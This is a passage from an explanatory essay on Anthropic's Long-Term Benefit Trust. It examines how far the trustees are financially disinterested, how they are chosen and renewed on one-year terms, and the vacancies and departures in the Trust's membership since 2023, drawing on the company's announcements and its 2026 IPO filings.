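# Trustee independence in Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

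## What the Trust is and which documents govern it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees who elect a majority of the company's board of directors. Anthropic, the artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, set up the Trust in 2023 and describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", meaning that they have no financial stake in the company. In most large companies, the people who invest money choose the directors. Because Anthropic gives most of that power to the trustees instead, the value of the arrangement depends on their independence from the company, its founders and its investors.

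### Stockholders, directors and the charter

A corporation raises money by selling shares of stock. Its stockholders elect a board of directors, which chooses and oversees the chief executive and other top managers who run the business. The corporation's charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets its basic rules, including which classes of stock exist and what each class may vote on. A class can carry votes, a claim on profits, or both. The Trust relies on stock that carries votes but no claim on the corporation's money.

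In its 2023 announcement of the Trust, Anthropic argued that under the usual rules, directors face pressure only from stockholders. Only stockholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors in stock, which ties their wealth to the share price. Lawyers dispute how far directors may favour customers or the public over stockholders, and Anthropic did not take a side.

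A public benefit corporation is a form of company under Delaware law whose directors must balance stockholders' financial returns, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic took this form before it created the Trust, and the purpose in its charter is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic (2026) assesses its progress towards that purpose in a *Public Benefit Report*, which it promises to publish every year and which ends with commentary from the Trust. Reuters reporters noted in *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), published by KSL, that the $1.5 trillion valuation then expected would make Anthropic the most highly valued public benefit corporation in the world.

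### Why the founders wanted more than a public benefit corporation

Anthropic's leaders thought the form was not enough because it doesn't change whom directors answer to. The law allows a director to vote to delay a profitable product that looks dangerous, but stockholders, who bear the cost of the delay, decide whether that director keeps the seat. The public benefits from the delay but has no vote.

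Anthropic's language about the duty has since become firmer. In 2023 the company wrote of the "legal latitude" directors have. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells stock to the public, describes the company as "required to balance" the three interests. Even with a duty to balance, directors decide how much weight each interest gets, so it still matters who appoints them.

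Anthropic's case for going further rested on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, such as a factory's smoke falling on its neighbours. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance serves the public less well as externalities grow, and that those of AI might be larger than any before. It named risks to national security, economic disruption and threats to humanity, as well as enormous benefits to health and safety. It also believed that laws and social norms, which restrain other industries with large externalities, had not caught up with AI.

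The company expected trustees to step in over rare, extreme events, not everyday commercial decisions, where it thought profit and public benefit mostly agree. Trustees could, for example, make sure the company's leaders have reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attack by states, when they are tempted to be first to market.

This reasoning supports giving someone other than stockholders a say over directors, but it does not show that five trustees should have that say. The public has no vote under the arrangement and relies on trustees who are supposed to act with its interests in mind. The reasoning is also the company's own account of its motives. The main legal account from the same period, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), also comes from people involved in creating the Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman were the outside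 lawyers who helped Anthropic design and draft the structure.

### A stockholder with votes and no money

Anthropic described the Trust as, in effect, "a different kind of stockholder". The Trust holds all of the company's Class T stock, which carries the power to elect and remove the Class T directors. The number of these directors rose in stages towards a majority of the board. The stock carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. In 2023 Morley and colleagues called its economic rights "limited" and its financial claim very small, but Anthropic says in the registration statement that it has no economic rights. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops, a charter amendment in September 2026 merged the class's thousand shares into one.

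The holder of that share is a trust in the legal sense, an arrangement in which trustees hold property and must use it as the founding document directs. Trustees usually hold property for somebody. If parents put money in trust for a child, for example, the child can sue trustees who squander it. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware permits under section 3556 of title 12 of its code. Its trustees pursue an aim and serve no named beneficiary. They therefore face no pressure from a beneficiary with a private interest, but there is also no beneficiary to take them to court, so enforcement depends on whom the trust agreement authorises to sue. A Delaware trust institution serves alongside them as an administrative trustee. It has narrow powers, which exist to keep the Trust under Delaware law and courts, and no part in choosing directors.

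The Trust's purpose mirrors the company's. Trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people it affects and with its public purpose. They have no mandate to put safety before everything else, because they must also weigh stockholders' returns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came to a similar view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) after closely reading the registration statement. The Trust looks to him like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

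Anthropic has described the Trust's aim more strongly at some times than at others. When the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the Trust an independent body "designed to help Anthropic achieve its public benefit mission". In its notice on Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, Anthropic described a body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". Holding a company to its mission takes a good deal more independence than helping it achieve one. The 2023 announcement says flatly that the Trust "is an independent body", whereas the later registration statement says it "is intended to operate as" one. Perhaps this is only the caution of securities lawyers, who know that investors can sue over a misstatement. Still, the later wording expresses an intention, which outsiders can check against the rules.

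### From a committee to an experiment

The idea for the Trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the investment documents for its Series A, an early sale of stock to private investors. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and Anthropic used the interval to rework the legal structure and look for candidates. John Morley of Yale Law School worked on the design with David Berger, Amy Simmerman and other lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini, and with Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors. They also "red teamed" the design, attacking it to find weaknesses. Wilson Sonsini still works for Anthropic, and the firm's lawyers appear on the cover of the registration statement.

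The Trust took its present form when Anthropic's Series C funding round closed in 2023 and the company amended its charter to create the Class T stock. At the same time, Series C and later investors gained the right to elect a director to a new board seat.

In its announcement, Anthropic called the Long-Term Benefit Trust "an experiment" and said it was not ready to offer the structure as an example for others. Morley and colleagues called it "a kind of modest experiment". Anthropic's stated reason for building in ways to change the Trust is that a first attempt at something so new could easily go wrong. One of these ways lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders make changes without the trustees' consent.

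### The governing documents and when they became public

For most of the Trust's existence, outsiders had to judge it from descriptions rather than its governing documents. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, listed three public sources: Anthropic's announcement, the article by Morley and colleagues, and a feature in Vox. The critic complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust on terms that outsiders could not read. By 7 October 2026 the charter was available, and loops worked from its text, but the trust agreement was still private.

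That ended on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its registration statement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through the 33 attached exhibits, which include five charter and bylaw documents, a stockholders' agreement, an investors' rights agreement, the trust agreement and a founder agreement.

| Document | What it controls | When it became public |
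| --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | The classes of stock, their voting rights and the company's public purpose | Available before the listing; charter and bylaw documents filed on 26 October 2026 as Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 |
| Trust agreement | The trustees' powers, duties, selection and removal | 26 October 2026, as Exhibit 99.1 |
| Voting agreement | Probably how its parties vote their stock in board elections; terms unknown | Still private on 7 October 2026; absent from Rijo's list of the exhibits |
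| Registration statement | Nothing by itself; it describes the structure for investors | 26 October 2026; in effect from 18 November 2026 |

The voting agreement is the least certain item. In private companies, voting agreements usually commit the main stockholders to vote for agreed board candidates. The evidence that the Trust is a party to Anthropic's is indirect. According to loops, the September charter exempts the Trust's "entry into the Voting Agreement" from counting as a transfer of its stock, and uses that agreement's definition of "Founders". This led loops to infer that the agreement was already in force and might bind the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. If it did, the trustees would have been less free than the charter alone suggests. Such agreements commonly end when a company lists its shares, and the newly filed stockholders' agreement may have taken over some of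 its terms. However, Rijo lists the exhibits by kind, so the absence of the voting agreement's title is weak evidence that its terms have ended.

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described a contract under which the trustees may ask the company for information and resources. No exhibit on Rijo's list has a title matching that description, though the terms could be in another document.

None of these documents is much use alone. In the September charter, loops found no provision that would let other stockholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not then public. Someone who read only the charter might have thought that stockholders could not override the Trust. The trustees' powers come from the charter and the trust agreement, not from the registration statement. The 26 October version of the registration statement was also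 preliminary, with notices on its cover that the information was incomplete and might change, and that the SEC had not passed judgment on its accuracy.

### The listing and the charter in force

Anthropic's Class A stock, its ordinary voting shares, began trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT on 19 November 2026, the day after the SEC declared the registration statement effective. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of Class N stock, which generally has no vote. Anthropic's officers have since begun to report their share dealings, as US law requires. Rao (2026) disclosed in *Form 4* that the chief financial officer sold 830,000 Class A shares on 27 November.

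Anthropic did not mention its charter when it announced that the sale had closed, but the charter it prepared for the listing has almost certainly replaced the September one. Under the plan in the registration statement, Anthropic was to issue a single share of Class F stock, with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, to a company owned by its co-founders just before completion. On completion it was to authorise Class E stock for employees, and a Delaware company needs charter authority to create a new class of common stock. On 7 October, loops also expected one more amendment right before the closing. Companies about to list usually file both the old charter and its replacement, so readers of Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 need to check which is which.

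### Five questions about independence

Now that the documents are public, readers can judge the trustees by the answers to five questions rather than relying on the company's description of them.

1. What may trustees own? A trustee with shares in Anthropic would gain from the very decisions that the Trust exists to check.
2. Who picks them? People without a cent in the company may still owe their seats to it, or hope that it will renew them.
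3. What can they do? Trustees with no real power could be perfectly independent and make no difference.
4. Who can undo what they do, or undo the Trust itself? On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and the employees together can overrule it.
5. Who can enforce the rules, given that a purpose trust has no beneficiary to go to court?

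## The rule that trustees hold no financial interest in Anthropic

Anthropic's trustees may not own shares in the company. The rest of the rule is less clear, because Anthropic has described it in three ways since 2023, and each would exclude a different set of people.

### How Anthropic has worded the rule

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic called the trustees "financially disinterested" and wrote that the Trust's arrangements were "designed to insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". When Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined the Trust, Anthropic wrote that new trustees "have no financial stake in Anthropic". It repeated this wording for Cuéllar in January 2026. Anthropic was most specific in its July 2026 notice on Bernanke, where it wrote that trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic, don't share in its profits" and receive compensation "only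 for their time and service". In the registration statement three months later, it again called the trustees "financially disinterested".

That first phrase is the broadest. Lawyers usually call people disinterested in a decision when they don't stand to gain or lose from it personally. A loan, a spouse's shares or the prospect of a job could all count if the interest is big enough to sway someone's judgment. The phrase is also the vaguest, because someone has to decide how big that is.

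The phrase "no financial stake in Anthropic" does not address the size of the stake. It covers loans to Anthropic as well as shares in it, but not stakes in other companies, so a trustee could probably hold a fortune in a supplier's stock. "No equity" is narrower because it rules out owning part of Anthropic but not lending to it. The July notice partly makes up for this by also banning profit sharing, which would rule out a bonus that rises with Anthropic's earnings.

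Read literally, the January sentence is about what new trustees own when they join, while the July sentence covers everyone on the Trust. Neither covers what people may own after they leave. Cuéllar left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

All of these are descriptions, and the binding terms are in the trust agreement. Someone checking a particular trustee could settle most doubtful cases by finding out from the agreement whether the rule counts holdings owned by family members or through funds, whether it ignores small amounts, how long it lasts, and whether trustees must report what they own.

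### What the wordings forbid, allow and leave open

Based only on Anthropic's public statements, the rule applies to the usual kinds of financial interest as follows. A more exact term in the trust agreement would change these results.

| Interest | Forbidden, allowed or silent | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in Anthropic | Forbidden | Every wording covers them |
| Options to buy shares | Forbidden, on an ordinary reading | An option is a financial stake, though no wording mentions options |
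| Funds that own Anthropic shares | Silent | The fund owns the shares and the trustee owns part of the fund |
| Shares owned by a spouse or child | Silent | The wordings describe the trustees' own interests |
| Loans to Anthropic | Forbidden by "no financial stake", but not by "no equity" | A lender has a stake without owning anything |
| Shares in Amazon, Google or other backers | Silent | The stake is in another company |
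| Shares in rivals | Silent | The stake is in another company |
| Pay for serving as a trustee | Allowed | The July 2026 notice permits it |
| Consulting fees from Anthropic | Unclear | "Service" might or might not include other work for the company |
| Anthropic's dealings with a trustee's employer | Silent | No wording mentions employers |

Any of the unaddressed items could keep a trustee from being "financially disinterested" if the sum were large enough, so the agreement's definition of that term matters a great deal.

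Debt biases people differently from stock. A lender earns the same interest whether or not Anthropic's value rises, and loses money only if the company can't pay, so a trustee who had lent it money might worry too much about spending and too little about everything else. Rijo describes an agreement under which the chip company Broadcom takes up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent, normally at 9% interest a year. Private individuals can't easily buy notes like these, though a fund might. Some debt also converts into stock. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that part of Amazon's holding came from notes that became shares when Anthropic listed. A person with such a note would have passed the "no equity" test only until the listing.

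Trustees' holdings in Anthropic's backers are a bigger gap in the rule. Zinner puts Amazon's share of the company after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. In October Kahn cited reports that the listing could value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, those stakes would be worth about $292 billion and $268 billion. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing capacity, and nearly all of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in spending commitments are for computing and infrastructure. A trustee with a lot of Amazon stock would therefore have two reasons to want Anthropic to grow fast, even without owning Anthropic shares. If the board held back a model because it looked dangerous, Amazon could lose money on both its stake and future sales.

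The effect of owning Google shares is harder to predict, because Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. A trustee with shares in a rival that had no stake in Anthropic would have the opposite bias, towards directors who would slow Anthropic down whether or not that served the public.

The lack of any mention of employers may matter most in practice. All five of the first trustees ran or had founded nonprofit organisations. In October 2026 the trustees were the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Fontaine; Bernanke, a fellow at the Brookings Institution; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. A large gift to their institution could be worth more to people in such posts than a few shares.

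The rule, as Anthropic describes it, does not cover a trustee who runs a charity that owns Anthropic stock or hopes for a grant from the company's new fund. Such a charity does better when the share price rises, so the trustee has reason to welcome a rise. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, and raised the possibility of "large donations to traditional nonprofits". That 5% would be worth $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation. The board, most of which the trustees elect, may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Some charities already own Anthropic stock. Rijo found two such charities in the exhibits, and both have given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an irrevocable right to vote their shares. The gap in the rule is not evidence that any trustee's employer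 has received such support.

### What trustees earn

The July 2026 notice confirms that trustees receive compensation but doesn't give the amount or name the payer. The 2023 announcement doesn't mention trustee pay. The trust agreement and the prospectus are the places to look for the amount and the payer.

Anthropic probably pays the trustees. The Trust's only known asset is a share that earns nothing, so the Trust has no obvious income to pay them with. The contract on resources that Morley and colleagues described also lets Anthropic refuse to cover a trustee expense that is clearly unreasonable, which suggests that the company funds the Trust.

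A fixed fee gives trustees no reason to favour stockholders, because it stays the same when the share price moves. It does give them a reason to keep the seat, and terms last only a year. Outsiders don't know the amount, so they can't tell how strong that reason is. A modest fee would hardly sway a former chair of the Federal Reserve, but several hundred thousand dollars a year might well matter to somebody on a nonprofit salary.

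The purpose of the fee is also unclear. Anthropic announced that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research and to "other areas of Anthropic's work" besides sitting on the Trust. It did not say whether this work was part of his service as a trustee or a separate job, or whether he would be paid extra for it. If "service" means anything a trustee does for the company, a promise to pay "only" for service doesn't limit much. Even if unpaid, research work also brings a trustee into regular contact with the managers the Trust exists to check.

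### One trustee with three interests

Suppose a trustee runs a health charity in Boston and has $800,000 in a fund that tracks the whole US stock market. The trustee's spouse is an Anthropic engineer who owns 10,000 of the company's Class A shares, worth $889,100 at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026.

The fund was no problem while Anthropic was private. Now that the company has listed, such funds will buy its shares once it qualifies for the indexes they track. If Anthropic came to make up 2% of the fund, the trustee would have $16,000 indirectly invested in the company, and a 10% rise in its share price would be worth $1,600 to them. The trustee would still meet a "hold no equity" rule, at least read literally, because the fund owns the shares. They would fail a "no financial stake" rule if it were read strictly. They would surely count as "financially disinterested", since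 $1,600 is too little to sway anyone's vote in a board election.

The same 10% rise would add $88,910 to the value of the spouse's shares, more than fifty times as much. Yet the trustee still passes the "no equity" test, because in Massachusetts, as in most states, stock that one spouse earns belongs to that spouse. In California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, what either spouse earns during the marriage generally belongs to both equally, so the trustee would own half of any shares the engineer had earned since the wedding and would break even the narrowest version of the rule. Only the "financially disinterested" wording would disqualify the trustee in both states, which is the sensible result because a household with $889,100 in Anthropic stock has an interest in Anthropic.

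The engineer may also have a say over the Trust. Employees are to receive Class E stock, which carries votes on certain limited matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trustees, so the engineer might vote on whether to undo their partner's work as a trustee.

The charity job passes every test as long as Anthropic has no connection to the charity. If the charity applied for $10 million from Anthropic's new fund, the trustee would still hold no equity and have no direct stake in the company. But the more the trustee's job, the salary or the charity's survival depended on the grant, the less disinterested the trustee would be.

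Taken literally, the strict wording would cover the $1,600, and the narrow wording would not cover the $88,910. A workable rule would ignore small holdings in diversified funds, count a spouse's shares as the trustee's own and require trustees to recuse themselves from decisions that affect their employers. Statutory definitions of independence often include such terms in some form. The trust agreement may contain them too, but Anthropic's announcements don't mention them.

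### Why the Trust's own stock earns nothing

The Trust itself has no financial interest in Anthropic either. Its Class T share has no economic rights, so it pays no dividends and would bring in nothing if someone bought the company. If the share did have economic rights, the Trust would hold a valuable stake in Anthropic, and the trustees would probably feel obliged to protect its value even though none of it was theirs. They might also come to rely on it for their fees. The arrangement suits investors too, because they give up votes to the Trust but no profit.

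The Class T share carries no economic rights, but this doesn't affect what else the trustees own. A trustee who also held a million Class A shares would care a great deal about Anthropic's share price, even though the Class T share paid nothing. The founders' Class F share and the employees' Class E stock also carry no economic rights, yet the founders have a financial interest in Anthropic because they own other stock in it. Kahn's description of the Trust's stock as having no economic value is accurate, but it isn't evidence about the trustees' own finances.

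The Trust had one way to get stock with a claim on profits. In the September charter, loops found a clause that let Class T stock be converted into ordinary common stock if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Even if the clause survives in the charter now in force, the Trust holds only one share, so a one-for-one conversion on 20 November would have gained it $88.91.

### Whether disinterest leads to good oversight

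The argument for the rule is that stockholders have a personal reason to put returns ahead of public safety when the two conflict. Trustees, who choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, are supposed to have no such reason and should therefore weigh the two more fairly.

The argument has a gap because Anthropic's wordings of the rule apply to trustees, while directors make the decisions. Nothing in those wordings stops a Class T director from owning shares. The contracts that Rijo lists include one on director pay, which may show whether these directors receive stock. If they do, they have the profit motive that the rule keeps out of the Trust, and the trustees have to offset it through their power to choose and remove directors.

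A more serious difficulty is that the rule removes trustees' financial reason to favour stockholders but gives them no reason to stand up to management. A trustee might suspect that the company is about to release a model without proper testing. Pressing the matter would mean weeks of work and a quarrel with the chief executive, who knows far more about the model. The trustee might also lose goodwill that makes the job easier, and perhaps another term. Any benefit would go to the public at large, and the trustee would lose nothing noticeable by keeping quiet.

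Barring trustees from holding a financial interest in Anthropic removes a harmful incentive, but it also removes a reason to pay attention. Owners watch managers because they lose money when managers waste it or hide bad news, which is much of the reason companies pay directors in stock. Losing that incentive would hardly matter for a judge, because the parties bring the dispute to court and argue it, but trustees have to find problems themselves and then raise them.

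Defenders of the rule can reply that people act for reasons other than money, such as reputation. Bernanke has far more to lose from being remembered as a passive overseer of a disaster than he could earn in fees. But reputation works best as a motive when outsiders can see who did what, and the Trust gives them little information. Its closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) takes up two pages at most, in a document that the company publishes. The public would certainly ask what the trustees had done after a visible catastrophe, but a trustee who gave way in private over a risk that never materialised would probably suffer no damage to their reputation.

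Trustees must use their powers for the Trust's purpose, and a conscientious person will do so even if nobody is likely to sue. But that purpose is to balance several interests, so trustees who never objected to anything could sincerely maintain that the company had struck the right balance every time. Morley and colleagues name the company and certain long-standing stockholders as the parties who may enforce the Trust, and neither seems likely to complain that trustees have been too easy on the company.

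The best of the three replies is that trustees can be chosen for their character. Some people do speak up when they stand to lose by it, and a body made up of them could work well without financial incentives. Anthropic says its board spent a year looking for the first trustees and wanted people of "strong character". When Stubbs joined, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, praised Stubbs's record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That quality is relevant, but the praise came from one of the executives Stubbs would have to confront, and disagreeing with other astronomers is different from overruling a company's leaders about their own product.

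The kind of expertise trustees have matters as well as their character. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good-governance body, which suggests its trustees would act on hidden accounts or a broken procedure. They may be slower to challenge a technical judgment that a model is safe, since that takes confidence in the subject as well as courage. A ban on owning stock doesn't give trustees either quality, so both depend on who selects them and by what criteria.

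## How trustees are chosen, renewed and replaced

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023, and the trustees have since elected four more. All nine took their seats before Anthropic published the trust agreement. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust's rules as undisclosed.

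### From the board's search to a vote of the trustees

Trustees elect new trustees, but someone else had to appoint the first ones. Anthropic's board did so before the Trust had elected any directors, so every director at the time owed their seat to the other stockholders, meaning the founders and investors.

According to Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees serve one-year terms and "future Trustees will be elected by a vote ...". When Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025, Anthropic said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", and it has used nearly the same words since. The 2023 sentence doesn't mention consultation, though the trust agreement may have required it all along.

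None of these announcements gives the number of votes a candidate needs, which depends on how the trust agreement counts empty seats. If a candidate needs a majority of the trustees in office, three votes are enough when there are four or five trustees, and two are enough when there are three. If a candidate needs a majority of all five seats, the number is always three, so a Trust with only three trustees would have to be unanimous. With four trustees, a two–two split would block an appointment under either rule unless the chair has a casting vote.

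Renewal presumably works by the same vote. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, has served since 2023 and should be on a fourth term by now, so any limit the agreement sets on reappointment is loose. Anthropic's announcements don't cover whether trustees vote on their own renewal or whether all the terms end on the same day. If all the terms end together, the outgoing trustees would re-elect one another as a group.

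The announcements don't describe removal either. The trust agreement could give that power to fellow trustees, the company or stockholders, and Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a trustee for breach of trust, among other grounds. It matters most whether the agreement requires a cause for removal, such as misconduct. If it doesn't, whoever holds the power could dismiss a troublesome trustee at any time instead of having to wait for the trustee's term to end, which is never more than a year away.

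Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted (Delaware has not), the default is that the remaining trustees can continue after a vacancy and nobody has to fill it. A trust agreement can instead set a deadline for filling vacancies or require a minimum number of trustees. The Trust's history suggests that Anthropic's agreement has no short deadline, or that nobody has enforced one.

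### What "in consultation with Anthropic" gives the company

Consultation could mean only that the trustees tell Anthropic whom they have chosen before they announce it. A stronger version would require them to submit names and hear objections before voting, and a still stronger one would require them to answer those objections in writing or wait for the company to finish its own vetting. If Anthropic had to agree, it would have a veto, but lawyers normally write "consent" or "approval" when they want to create one.

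Anthropic has used "consult" in the weaker sense elsewhere. Its board has approved changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models, after consulting the trustees. In that process, the trustees advise and the board decides. If the rule on new trustees uses the word the same way, Anthropic can argue against a candidate, but the trustees can still elect that candidate. This is the most natural reading, though the agreement's text would settle it.

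Even if the company only has a right to be heard on appointments, it can have a lot of influence over them. Fontaine said on joining that "my conversations with Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had shown that Anthropic took the challenges seriously, so at least one candidate spoke with the chief executive and the president before taking the seat. It makes sense for candidates to meet the people they would oversee. But a candidate who senses that the chief executive is unenthusiastic may withdraw, and trustees who rely on managers for information may not want to start a colleague's term with a quarrel. In either case, the company would in effect block the appointment without having a formal veto.

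It also matters whom the trustees consult at Anthropic. The board consists mostly of directors the trustees elected, while consulting the executives gives the people under oversight a say in who oversees them. Fontaine's remark and Anthropic's announcements both suggest that the trustees consult the executives. Anthropic released praise from Dario or Daniela Amodei for each of the four trustees elected since 2023. Kahn wrote that Anthropic "has named" Stubbs, although the trustees formally made the choice.

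The praise is ordinary corporate courtesy, and Anthropic would have published it whether the company was only consulted on appointments or could veto them. An appointment the trustees made over the company's objection, or a candidate they dropped because of one, would be much better evidence of the company's influence. Without naming anyone, the trustees could state in their yearly commentary how many candidates the company had opposed and how many of those they elected.

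### Trustees who answer to one another

Many charities and private foundations let their boards choose their own successors. One advantage of this method for the Trust is that investors have no vote in the procedure Anthropic describes. With hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, they would have good reason to choose trustees friendly to them. Existing trustees also know what the job involves and can look for skills the group lacks.

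The drawback is that trustees who become passive or too fond of the company can re-elect one another and recruit more people like themselves, and nobody else can vote them out. By contrast, voters can replace a weak legislature, and stockholders can in principle replace a weak board.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who came from a fairly small circle. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that Shah was once a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell has long recommended grants to programmes run by Evidence Action, the charity that another first trustee, Kanika Bahl, leads. A third, Zachary Robinson, became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement that GiveWell's research helped to inspire. The trustees have since gone well outside that circle, electing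 a foreign policy specialist, a former judge, a former central banker and an astrophysicist. People who pick their own colleagues tend to pick from their own circles, but so far self-selection has changed the Trust's membership more than it has preserved it. This counts against the fear that the founding group would choose people like themselves.

Those choices raise another doubt, about what the trustees are looking for. In its announcements, Anthropic presents new trustees largely as advisers. Daniela Amodei said Bernanke's judgment would "make us better" at anticipating AI's effects on workers and economies, and Fontaine said he was pleased to lend his expertise. An overseer needs an adviser's knowledge and contacts but must also be willing to tell the company no, and a search for good advisers may not find people who will. When Bernanke joined, Shah did name "expertise, independence,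 and sound judgment" as the standard for trustees, but the announcements contain much more detail about expertise than about independence.

### One year at a time

A one-year term makes mistakes easy to correct, because a trustee who misses meetings or turns out to have a conflict of interest can leave at the end of the year without anyone having to make an accusation. That is useful for a body with only five members and no model to copy. Busy people may also accept a one-year term when they would refuse a five-year one.

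However, the same arrangement makes it easy to remove a dissenter. Trustees who want to stay must keep the support of enough colleagues every year, and colleagues who decline to re-elect them do not have to explain why. By contrast, a full term for a Federal Reserve governor lasts fourteen years, and a governor who has served one cannot have another, so governors can make enemies without risking reappointment.

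Anthropic's description of the rules gives the company no vote on renewals. Executives who wanted a critic gone would therefore have to persuade the other trustees. That protects the critic, but less so when the Trust is short of members. With three in office and a simple majority rule, executives might need to persuade only two people. Anthropic's description mentions consultation on "new Trustees", so read literally, it gives the company no say over whether a sitting trustee continues. If the agreement also requires consultation each time a term ends, the company takes part in a yearly review of every trustee.

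A longer term, such as four years without renewal, would better protect trustees who dissent, provided they could be removed only for a serious cause. It would also keep a poorly chosen trustee in office longer. Anthropic's preference for one-year terms made sense in 2023, when the structure was new and untested, but makes less sense now that the Trust elects a majority of the board of a listed company.

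### Every trustee since 2023

The table lists the people who have served, in order of arrival, with the reasons Anthropic gave for each departure. Lichtenberg dates Bernanke's arrival to June 2026, but Anthropic announced it on 9 July.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Serving in October 2026 | – |
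| Jason Matheny | Head of the policy research organisation RAND | 2023 | December 2023 | To prevent possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher; founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 | Announced 21 January 2026 | Had "concluded" the term |
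| Zachary Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US; later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | Announced 21 January 2026 | Had "concluded" the term |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Serving in October 2026 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice; president of the Carnegie Endowment | 21 January 2026 | August 2026 | To become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |
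| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | 9 July 2026 | Serving in October 2026 | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | 21 October 2026 | Serving in October 2026 | – |

Shah is the only remaining trustee of the five whom Anthropic's board picked. None of the departures is publicly known to have followed a disagreement. Anthropic said that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", which could describe trustees who no longer wanted to serve or trustees whose colleagues had voted against them. Both praised the company's leaders when they left. Bahl had been "impressed by the seriousness" with which they approached safety, and Robinson admired a commitment that had lasted as the company grew. These statements make a bitter dispute seem unlikely, although people leaving a board usually say something polite.

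The Trust had all five trustees only for the first few months after it became public. At least one seat has been empty since Matheny left in December 2023. After Christiano's departure, Anthropic wrote that the trustees would elect replacements in due course, but the first replacement, Fontaine, joined a year and a half after Matheny left. Based on the announcement dates, the Trust had three members for about 22 of the 38 months from September 2023 to November 2026.

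Some of the delay has innocent explanations. Anthropic's board needed a year to find the first trustees, and the ban on financial interests rules out many people who know the industry well. The pace has also picked up. The trustees elected three people in 2026, and Stubbs joined eleven weeks after Anthropic hired Cuéllar. But one of the five seats was still empty when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The trustees were also slow to fill one of their seats on the company's board, which loops found empty in early October.

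Vacancies concentrate power in the remaining trustees. When the Trust has three members and two votes suffice, two people can decide who controls a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Vacancies also make each departure more disruptive and leave fewer trustees to notice when a colleague has grown too close to management. A rule requiring the trustees to fill a seat within six months, or publish their reasons for not doing so, would place little burden on them.

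### Cuéllar's move from the Trust to the company

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a trustee for a little over six months. When he joined in January 2026, he planned to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. On 9 July, Anthropic listed him among trustees who were "independent of the company's management and investors". On 4 August, it named him its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

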